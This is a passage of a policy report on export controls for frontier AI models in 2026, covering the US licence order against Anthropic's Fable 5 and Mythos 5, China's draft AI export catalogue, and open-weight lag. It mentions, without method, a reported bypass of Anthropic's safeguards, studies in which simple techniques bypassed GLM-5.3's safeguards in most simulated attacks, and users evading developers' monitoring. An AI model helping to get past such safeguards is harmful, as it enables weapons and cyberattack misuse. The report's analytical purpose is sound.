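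Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) quotes the explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published on 19 November. BIS had never enforced the rule, so there is no record of how a control on model weights would work in practice.

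The November rule also mentions the danger that advanced AI could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, but its main new controls are on chips and computing power. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that remotely supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other embargoed countries.

### The letter to Anthropic

Between the announcement and the formal removal, the government used a different method to control two models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and Claude Mythos 5 to a limited group. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one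 company that a particular export now needs a licence. Officials were worried about a reported way to bypass the models' safeguards.

News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports the central requirement that Anthropic have a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This included foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence, among them some of Anthropic's employees.

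Anthropic received the US government's letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | A presidential order starts work on voluntary government testing of new models |
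| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence; Anthropic shuts both models down worldwide |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

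The partial release of 26 June covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use Mythos 5. Everyone else still needed a licence, and Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick kept the power to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

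In return for the full withdrawal, Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how to release these and future models. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that the department could reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also said it would give the government new models to test before their release, and would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating ways to bypass safeguards.

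### Two accounts of the dispute

In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials say that Anthropic brushed off their concerns and could have avoided the controls by taking them seriously. A source close to Anthropic said that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Nearly all these people spoke anonymously and had an interest in defending their side.

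Anthropic publicly argued that the problem was minor and that other available models could do the same things without anyone bypassing their safeguards. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow weakness, and said the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

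Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he neither confirmed nor denied that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, but said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He said such assessments are done at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

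Which account is right depends largely on what other models could do in June. If Anthropic was right, the order denied foreign intelligence services very little, because they could have used a competitor's product. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

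Some observers suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out because of its earlier quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) gives some evidence against this, reporting that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. But OpenAI agreed, so it is unclear whether the government would have sent OpenAI a similar letter if it had refused.

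### The legal grounds

Lutnick's letter relied on two powers. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The military-intelligence regulation is a poor fit for the order because it concerns particular countries, while the order required the same licence for every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for its fear, but the law firm knew of no precedent for using this regulation to require licences worldwide.

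The emerging-technology power had apparently never been used before, according to an expert cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. The House members pointed out that Congress had attached conditions to the power, including consultation between departments and public notice, and asked whether the Commerce Department had met them. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that none was required. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but need not approve is-informed letters. That may be a good answer for the military-intelligence regulation, which provides for such letters, but it is less convincing for the emerging-technology power, which has its own procedure.

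It is also unclear whether the models were "technology". The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not name such an item. The American regulations, like the EU's, mention "models" in their definition of technology, but Mayer Brown traces that word back to at least 1996.

Even if the models were technology, the controls applied only if Anthropic had exported them. It had not sent anyone the weights, and BIS had advised for years that using software online is not an export. For access by foreigners inside the United States, the government had to show a "release" of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a release has to reveal the technology itself, and that a user of Fable 5 sees only the model's answers.

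The essay considers a possible reply, that access to a model's answers is a slow way of obtaining the model. In a process called distillation, a developer can ask a model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But American rules do not treat giving a foreigner object code, the machine-readable form of a program, as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. The comparison is persuasive for an ordinary customer who asks a few questions a day, but weaker for a laboratory that sends millions.

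Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that a model's answer might count as technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item, whatever the legal status of the model itself. This theory would suit weapons uplift better. The June letter did not take this approach, since it named the two models and no particular answers. If BIS did take it, a company could comply by blocking certain answers without shutting down the model.

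A future letter about chemical or biological weapons might also have a stronger legal basis. Just Security explains that the 2018 act lets the Commerce Department send is-informed letters about any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly sent such letters about chip exports to particular Chinese buyers. But those letters name a suspicious customer, which a letter about a chatbot could seldom do.

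### The lawsuit and the questions left open

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the United States on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. The company had built its product on Fable 5 and told the court it had a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the company wanted the judge to cancel the order and would also seek an injunction against its enforcement.

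Legion mainly argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal powers. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which the president may not restrict under American sanctions law. This argument looks weaker, because the department relied on export-control law, which has no such limit. The export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic could plausibly have used that exemption.

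The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and no ruling in the case had become public by early December. A judge may well find the case moot, though Legion could answer that the department has kept the right to reimpose the requirement. For now the dispute has ended much as Daniel Bernstein's encryption case did, with the government changing course before a court settled the question.

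Members of Congress from both parties were uneasy about the method. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, since the presidential order of 2 June asks companies to share new models with officials up to 30 days before release but does not require it. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate.

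His answer probably describes the episode's most lasting effect. No statute required Anthropic to give officials its future models before release, but the company agreed to do so after losing two products overnight. The law firm Spencer Fane's commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) warns that the settlement's terms still need careful scrutiny. A company considering whether to cooperate has to guess what would bring another letter, because the department has not published a test that a model must pass.

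Kessler expected the government to write more rules on model releases. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could do this by using 0Y521, a temporary category for items that do not yet have a permanent place on the control list. Once it has identified the technical parameters that make a model worrying, BIS could publish them there, and developers would then at least know the threshold.

### Fast to impose, hard to aim

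The June order took effect within hours, whereas BIS had taken between two months and eight years to apply the regimes' software entries. Lutnick could also correct the order quickly, narrowing it after two weeks and withdrawing it four days later.

To act this fast, the government gave up public notice and other departments' advice. The speed was also possible because Anthropic ran both models itself or through partner cloud companies and obeyed the letter at once, despite disagreeing with it. A letter could not have recalled weights that people had already downloaded.

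Export law was much less effective at separating dangerous uses from harmless ones. It sorts people by nationality and location, but neither shows whether a user is dangerous. If Anthropic could have identified its American users, those users could have kept access to Fable 5, including any who wanted to misuse it. The shutdown stopped potential attackers in the United States only because the company could not tell them from foreigners. Applying for an individual licence for each foreign user would also have been impractical.

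The order also covered everything the models could do, so Legion's lawyers and programmers lost access because of a concern unrelated to legal software. Many business customers had connected Anthropic's models to their own products and internal tools. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every such connection and identify which foreign employees or contractors could use it to reach the models. An American firm with one Indian engineer on a work visa might have had to rebuild its system even if Anthropic had kept serving Americans.

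In principle, the department could have issued a narrower order, requiring Anthropic to restrict the abilities in question for all users until it had fixed the weakness and leaving the rest of Fable 5 available. But that would have been a product-safety measure, and export law gives BIS power over transfers to foreigners, not over the safety of products sold to Americans.

### How allies reacted

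The 2025 rule had exempted 18 partner countries, but the June letter made no exception for allies. Before the order, Anthropic had given organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos so that they could find weaknesses in their own systems. These organisations included health care, power and water providers, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), a Reuters report. The order was meant to protect the United States from foreign spies, but it also took a defensive tool away from hospitals and utilities in friendly countries. The partial release on 26 June did not restore their access because it was for American organisations.

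The order came three days before the G7 summit in Evian, France, and overshadowed its discussion of AI. President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of advanced models, but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He urged the United States not to keep the best AI for itself and warned that American companies would lose value if their government could cut off customers at will. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset".

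At the opening dinner, leaders and officials raised with Lutnick a possible compromise in which the United States would give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. Diplomats said these partners might be countries or companies. Macron discussed the idea with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum to agree on testing standards and provide impartial analysis of what models can do.

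The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* noted that none of this produced a binding commitment. Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) judged that the summit had avoided questions about how other countries use AI developed in the United States and China. The allies regained access two weeks later because Anthropic and the Commerce Department reached their own agreement.

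The interruption probably did little practical damage to most foreign customers, since it was short and they could switch to other models. The damage to trust may last longer. Zach Meyers of CERRE, another Brussels think tank, said the episode showed how vulnerable Europe and Canada would be if they lost access to advanced models. Macron promised more money for French AI companies in case cooperation with the United States failed.

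If other governments do the same, future American controls will cover fewer of the models that people abroad use. The United States would then need more help from allied governments, which remember that it treated them the same as other countries in June 2026.

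## China outside most regimes, with its own controls on AI models

China has most of the leading AI developers outside the United States, but it belongs to only one of the four regimes, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. On 16 October 2026, the Chinese government proposed its own export controls on advanced AI models.

### One regime out of four

China first encountered export controls as a target of CoCom. It later built its own system step by step, partly in response to what it saw as the use of trade as a weapon, according to a 2026 report by Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Rogier Creemers for China Kennisnetwerk, a Dutch research network.

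China was slow to control its own sensitive exports. Huang (2012), in *Bridging the gap*, writes that its controls were weak in the early 1980s and that the first important reforms came in the mid-to-late 1990s. According to SIPRI, Western governments regarded China as a source of dangerous technology until the early 2000s. By 2004 its rules had improved and its relations with the United States were fairly stable, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted it that year.

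China also applied to the other three regimes in the 2000s. According to SIPRI, members' continuing concerns about Chinese proliferation stalled the applications, and China then lost interest in joining. China had promised to follow the missile regime's guidelines and had issued its own missile regulations. These drew on other countries' practice, according to a government white paper reprinted in China Daily's *China's Export Controls*. But regulations do not prove that officials enforce them, and a single doubtful member can block an applicant.

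Keeping China out also has a drawback for the members. If Japan refuses to sell a listed fermenter to a suspicious laboratory, it tells only the other Australia Group members. The laboratory can then try a Chinese supplier whose government doesn't know about the refusal.

### Objections at the United Nations

China accepts export controls in principle, and the State Council Information Office called them "a standard international practice" in the 2021 white paper. But Chinese diplomats object to how other countries use them. China's three General Assembly resolutions since 2021 describe national and multilateral controls as "undue restrictions" on the right of states, especially developing ones, to benefit from peaceful technology.

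That right has a legal basis in the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which all combine limits on weapons with promises of peaceful cooperation. In 2022 Chinese diplomats went further and left open the possibility of alternatives to the regimes. The 2024 resolution was milder and asked states only to draw up "guiding principles as appropriate".

Chinese officials also accuse other governments of defining national security too broadly, but China has done much the same. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In October 2025 it claimed control over certain critical materials even after they had left China, then suspended the measure for a year after an agreement between Presidents Trump and Xi. SIPRI finds that these controls go far beyond the regimes' lists. China also helps revise the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists,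 so its main complaint seems to be about controls that others write without it.

### What Chinese law borrows

The Export Control Law of 2020 gave China a single framework for dual-use, military and nuclear exports. Regulations on dual-use items followed in 2024 and made the national control lists more detailed and closer to those of Wassenaar and the other regimes. As a result, China now applies many of the regimes' standards without belonging to most of them.

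The law also has a catch-all provision, which the Ministry of Commerce (2025) used in an announcement on rare earths. The announcement required a licence for unlisted goods, technology or services if the exporter knew they would substantially help rare-earth mining or processing abroad. Officials could write a similar rule for AI services that help a weapons programme, though it would also depend on what the exporter knew.

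Other parts of China's system resemble American law more than the regimes' guidelines. China has a watch list for foreign companies that do not cooperate with checks on end use, and it applies its rules to some foreign products that contain Chinese components. According to the University of Cologne's *China's export control of dual use items* (2026), Chinese companies need the Ministry of Commerce's approval to cooperate with a foreign government's inspections. That would complicate any AI agreement that relied on countries sending inspectors to each other's developers.

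The AI proposals belong to a different part of Chinese law. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, China has three main lists of controlled exports. Two cover dual-use items, and the third is a catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. The catalogue is based on foreign-trade law and protects industrial advantages as well as security. In July 2025, for example, officials added several technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. When the ministry last reissued the whole catalogue, it noted that dual-use technologies come under the separate export-control system (Ministry of Commerce, 2023). The proposals would place AI models in the catalogue alongside battery and solar-panel technologies, although officials could still add a model to a dual-use list later.

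### Announcement No. 48

The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published the proposal as Announcement No. 48 (Ministry of Commerce, 2026). It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The AI items concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The proposal would ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and require a licence for the other 26.

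The proposed bans include technology that uses AI to generate malicious code or mutate it (rewrite it so that security software no longer recognises it). The ministries would also ban exports of models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in its data law, and of high-performance agents intended mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Exporting AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities would require only a licence, presumably because defenders also use it.

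The ban on exporting malicious-code technology is the closest either government has come to a control-list entry for a dangerous AI ability, but its scope is unclear. Any strong general model can write malicious code if its safeguards fail, so a broad reading would ban the export of models that officials say companies may release openly. Officials therefore probably mean only tools built to write malicious code.

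For large models in general, Rong (2026), in *No Escape Now, China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, an article for a Chinese news magazine, lists three tests. The core technology of a model would need a licence if the model met any one of them:

- at least 10²⁶ operations of training compute;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- abilities that rank among the top ten in the world.

The first threshold is the same as in the American entry of January 2025. The second covers some models that the first would miss, because only active parameters add to the compute. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion for each token, and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 5 × 10¹⁰ × 3 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴, operations, which is about an eleventh of the compute threshold. The model would still need a licence if officials counted all its parameters, as Rong does.

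The top-ten test solves one problem with fixed thresholds, since nobody has to revise it as models improve. But if a rival released a better model, the tenth-best model would become the eleventh and might no longer need a licence, although it would be just as useful to a weapon-maker as before. Rankings also differ, so officials would have to choose one.

None of the three tests measures danger, and none would cover small specialised tools such as Evo 2. The ministries did propose banning exports of certain technology for work with pathogens, but that is one of the five biomedical items, not one of the 23 AI items.

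For agents, the draft instead sets thresholds for what they can do. An agent would need a licence if it could plan a chain of at least 20 subtasks, dividing up the work with 80% accuracy and completing 90% of the subtasks. It would also need one if it could coordinate at least 60 agents at once, or choose correctly among 200 or more outside tools 90% of the time, subject to some further conditions. An export-control regime might use measured capabilities like these. But success rates depend heavily on the tasks, and an agent that books holidays could meet the same thresholds as one that plans cyberattacks.

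### Exemptions and near-automatic licences

The controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. Several Chinese models that exceed the thresholds are already available to download. Science and Technology Daily's *Domestic Open-Source Large Models Reach New Heights in Parameter Scale* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, the comparison model in the Beam trial, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Rong adds that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but would meet the top-ten test. Neither would face new limits in its published form. ERNIE 5.0, which also has more than 2 trillion parameters, would be affected because its weights are closed.

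Future open releases would need a licence, but the Commerce Ministry promises that companies can basically export as soon as they report (CCTV News, *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Catalogue*, 2026). The same treatment would apply to joint research using foreign resources, work on international standards, and computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad.

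Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, because the ministry does not count this as exporting the model's technology. It would count installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers as an export, but a lightweight version that runs on the customer's own device would be exempt.

| | American entry, January 2025 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
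|---|---|---|
| Large models covered | Closed models above 10²⁶ operations | Models that meet any one of three tests, or that developers trained on sensitive national data |
| Weights already public | Exempt | Exempt |
| New open releases | Exempt | Near-automatic licence |
| Online use from abroad | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Easier terms abroad | Firms from 18 partner countries, in secure data centres | Chinese companies' own clouds |
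| Status in early December 2026 | Removed without ever being enforced | Draft, with a registration duty in force |

Both governments wrote controls that would mainly affect closed weights, and neither control would stop a novice abroad from asking a chatbot about weapons.

### What is in force

Only the registration duty has taken effect. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before they transfer ownership of any of the 40 technologies to someone abroad, license one for use abroad, or let a foreign party become the owner or controller of the company that holds one. The ministry can also order registration in other cases. The duty covers exports that were already under way and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect.

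A company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. It then reports the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. These requirements suit a sale better than an open release, which has no particular recipient, but officials seem to expect developers to register open releases too. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites a 22 October report by an account affiliated with state television that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. The article calls this an approval, but the announcement requires companies only to register.

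The bans, licences and exemptions remain proposals. The public could comment until 15 November, and no final catalogue had appeared by early December. The ministry's previous draft of the full catalogue (2022) was open for comment until 28 January 2023, and the final version came out almost 11 months later. At the same pace, the AI controls would take effect in October 2027, though a list of 40 additions may need less work than a rewritten catalogue.

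The text may also become narrower. The 2022 draft had seven new entries, while the final catalogue had four. *Changing with the Times* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a commentary by the law firm Han Kun, explains that officials limited or clarified some entries on frontier technologies after hearing from industry. Chinese AI companies have probably asked for similar changes this time, since foreign customers are an important market for them.

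### Security, business and rivalry

The ministry's spokesperson gave a reason that any export-control regime could endorse, saying that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could harm both China's security and that of humanity as a whole if they obtained technology such as AI-driven malicious code. The spokesperson also said that the revision was routine and not aimed at any country. Independent reporting gives reason to take the security concern seriously. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Beijing had been worried by models such as Anthropic's Mythos, whose abilities could make cyberattacks much more powerful.

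However, most of the draft is poorly suited to that concern. A criminal could still use a restricted model online or download one after its release. The ministry also promises to take technologies off the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. This makes sense for protecting a commercial lead, but an old model that can help someone attack a power grid is still dangerous after a better one comes out.

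Rong sees the proposal as the start of a period in which "technology sovereignty" comes first, and connects it with Manus, an AI agent developed in China. The company behind Manus moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta announced that it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026. Officials appear to have written the duty to register a change of control with Manus in mind. The duty would do little to stop terrorists from obtaining a model, because they are more likely to download one than to buy its developer.

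*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who give a commercial explanation. They say China now exports technology as well as importing it, and needs to protect its core technologies. Foreign reports put more weight on competition with Washington. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), citing the Financial Times, described similar consultations with chip companies.

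The October draft is less restrictive than those reports suggested. Officials promised quick licences for open releases, which suggests that the draft's main purpose is not to keep the best Chinese models from Americans. Even with automatic licences, however, officials would know about each release in advance, and they could later slow approvals without changing the list. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, warned that support for open weights might be less durable than Chinese developers believed, although the developers said they had felt no pressure to close their models.

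Chinese officials also plan to give members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai, easier terms for exports connected with training, technology sharing and joint rule-making. None of its 29 founding signatories is a major Western democracy. The American rule of 2025 similarly favoured 18 countries. If both approaches last, developing countries may have to choose between two sets of privileges, a situation close to the one criticised in the UN resolutions.

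### Three ways to involve China

Joining the regimes would do the most to bring China into existing work on control lists. The Australia Group would gain one of the two leading producers of biological AI tools, and China and the current members would learn about each other's refused licences. SIPRI suggests that members review China's pending applications, which might encourage China to bring its national controls closer to the agreed lists, but it describes this as highly challenging at present.

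India belongs to all three regimes that China does not, and could block China from joining them in response to China's resistance in the nuclear group. The United States could also object. The Australia Group is attractive for AI because its members can agree on changes, and it might lose that ability if China joined and gained a veto. At a workshop in Canberra in September, Australian officials and researchers discussed how the confrontation between China and the United States was affecting the regimes (SIPRI 2026). The published account mentions steps to preserve the regimes' legitimacy, but not Chinese membership.

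China could take a smaller step without anyone's consent by declaring that it will follow the Australia Group's guidelines and lists. That would commit it to any AI entry that the group adopted and China chose to copy. But China would have no vote on the entry, and Chinese diplomats have spent five years criticising rules made this way.

Parallel national controls do not require a vote. China and the United States arrived at the same compute threshold without negotiating it, perhaps because Chinese officials borrowed the American number. The match is of limited use because the American rule is no longer in force and neither version restricts open weights. Each government could also drop its control in exchange for something it wanted, as China did with its controls on critical materials.

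It would be more useful for the United States and China to match their controls on a narrower set of items. The United States could adopt its own ban on exporting tools built for AI-driven malicious code, and both countries could add models that had failed an agreed test on biological weapons. An export ban would not stop either country's intelligence services from using such tools, which makes it easier for both governments to accept but less reassuring to everyone else. Without shared tests, each country would still have to trust the other's account of which models it had restricted.

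**A bilateral understanding** between the United States and China could supply those tests. The two governments have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They could use these to agree on which abilities are too dangerous to release, to warn each other when a model acquires one, and to delay the publication of its weights. Only these two governments would have to consent, and they have authority over most of the leading developers.

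Chinese law could accommodate such an agreement, because the catalogue's principles allow the government to ban a technology when an international agreement requires it, as well as to protect security or public health. An American administration could use its own export law, as it did in June.

The main risk is that the talks become part of wider trade bargaining. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) links to its earlier report that the AI dialogue was part of the same package as mutual tariff cuts and additional flights, so a tariff dispute could end the dialogue. The two governments would also be setting rules for developers in France, Japan and elsewhere without consulting them, and any of those developers could publish a model that the understanding did not cover. Even so, a short list of forbidden abilities, which each country enforces through its own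 law, looks more achievable than Chinese membership of another regime. The allies could later propose the same list to the Australia Group, where China's absence would then matter less.

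## Open weights, online access and enforcement

Suppose regime members have agreed to control general models that fail a test on weapons uplift, and a developer has just finished such a model. A would-be weapon-maker could use the model online, or download the weights if the developer published them. He could also get the weights privately from someone who has them, steal them, or live in the developer's own country. Export law treats these routes very differently.

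### Published weights

Publishing technology or software is the simplest way to remove it from export control. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts unclassified technology or software from the American rules once the public can obtain it and pass it on freely, for instance from an open website. The upload itself counts as publication, so the developer doesn't need a licence first.

The regimes' lists have a similar exemption. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) exempts software and technology "in the public domain", which the European Commission's list defines as available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright does not count as a restriction, so a developer who lets anyone download and share a model has put it in the public domain for this purpose. A more careful developer who vets each applicant and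 forbids them to pass the weights on may need a licence for every applicant abroad, because the model is not in the public domain.

Governments still control some published files. The United States controls files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun, as well as some published encryption software. The EU's nuclear category exempts published technology but not published software. Drafters could control the weights of listed models in the same way, so that a developer would need a licence before uploading them. The gun rule is the closest precedent because weights, like the files for a printable gun, are meant for a machine to run rather than a person to read.

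Scientists have a separate exemption, which the EU and the United States define differently. The EU exempts technology from "basic scientific research", meaning work that mainly seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles and has no specific practical aim. The American exemption, set out in BIS's *§ 734.8 “Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, requires that scientists intend to publish their results and have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national-security reasons. A university team that trains a model to design antiviral drugs has a practical aim, so it would probably fail the European test, but it could pass the American one.

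The American test can also penalise caution. If the team decides its model is too dangerous to publish, the exemption ends, and sending the weights to a co-author in Delhi could require a licence. As a partial remedy, researchers can let the government review their work before publication and keep the exemption if they release it in line with that review.

Officials can easily detect a public release but can do little about it afterwards. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its successor, GLM-5.3, has some safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reports that simple techniques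 bypassed these safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks.

### How much delay a control could buy

If open releases stay exempt, a control on closed models works only until somebody releases an equivalent open model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the number of days between a publicly available closed model first reaching a given score on a combined index of AI tests and the release of an open model's weights with the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in early December, came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had come out in the following 29 days.

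For a control on Fable 5.1, the relevant figure is 64 days. A foreigner who lost access to that model on its release day would have waited that long for an open one as good. If the control starts later, it buys less:

delay = lag − time between the model's release and the start of the control

If the result is negative, the control causes no delay. The lag also varies by skill. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open models were further behind on hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro was overall. In October 2026, Barry reached a similar result for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, also gives an average lag for general ability.

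| Estimate | Ability | Lag | Delay if the control starts two months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, for Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days | A few days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months | 2 months |
| AISI, for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months | 2–5 months |
| Barry, for GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months | 4–5 months |

The United States took two months to apply the Australia Group's entry on DNA software after members adopted it. Wassenaar members take about a year just to agree on a new entry. If they started only after a dangerous model appeared, open models would have caught up by the time they agreed, according to every estimate in the table. A general entry already in force would apply for the whole period before open models caught up, so members would do better to agree on a test in advance than to react to particular models.

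The June order against Anthropic started three days after Fable 5's release on 9 June. Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5's score by 4 November, so even a permanent order would have delayed access to that level of capability by at most 145 days. If China had blocked Kimi's release, Amazon's release of the weights of Ergo, the best American open model, would still have ended the delay 27 days later. A control on open releases would therefore have to apply to American companies as well as Chinese ones.

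These figures are only a rough guide to weapons uplift, because none of the four estimates measures how much a model helps someone build a weapon. SaferAI did, however, put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology as well as hacking. The trend is also unclear, since AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

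A control on online access might itself lengthen the lag, because developers who lost access to the best closed models could do less distillation. Nobody knows how much this would slow them down.

### Online access

Most users of closed models never receive the weights, and for years US authorities did not treat online use as a software export.

In the first ruling, BIS (2009) told a company that rents out computing power that its service was not subject to the export regulations, because it sent the customer no goods, software or technology. The company also did not have to ask about customers' nationality. According to Learn Export Compliance's *What happens in the cloud stays in the cloud*, BIS added in 2011 that a foreign employee who maintains a cloud provider's servers does not receive an export of the customers' files just by doing that work.

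BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) deals with customers who run a program on an American server without downloading it. BIS found that this was not an export of software, even if the customer was a foreign government and the program contained encryption that would normally need a licence for such a buyer.

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic took the opposite position and treated online access as a release of controlled technology. Mayer Brown points out that all three opinions were still on BIS's website at the time. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that power. The firm adds that the letter could be read to cover almost any AI service with foreign users, or only models that produce offensive hacking tools.

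China's draft follows the older American approach and does not treat online use as an export. This is a more natural reading of laws about transfers, but it suits chatbots less well than it suited the programs of 2014. BIS wrote that year that "there may be export of technology" when a foreign customer uses an American server. An accounting program mostly returns the customer's own figures in a new form, while a chatbot can give the customer new instructions. This difference supports Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that an answer might count as technology even if the model does not.

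Breaches should be easier to detect online than on any other route, because every question passes through the developer's servers. The developer can look for suspicious questions and compare them with payment details and locations. But a careful user can disguise their location and split a project among several accounts or companies so that no single conversation looks alarming.

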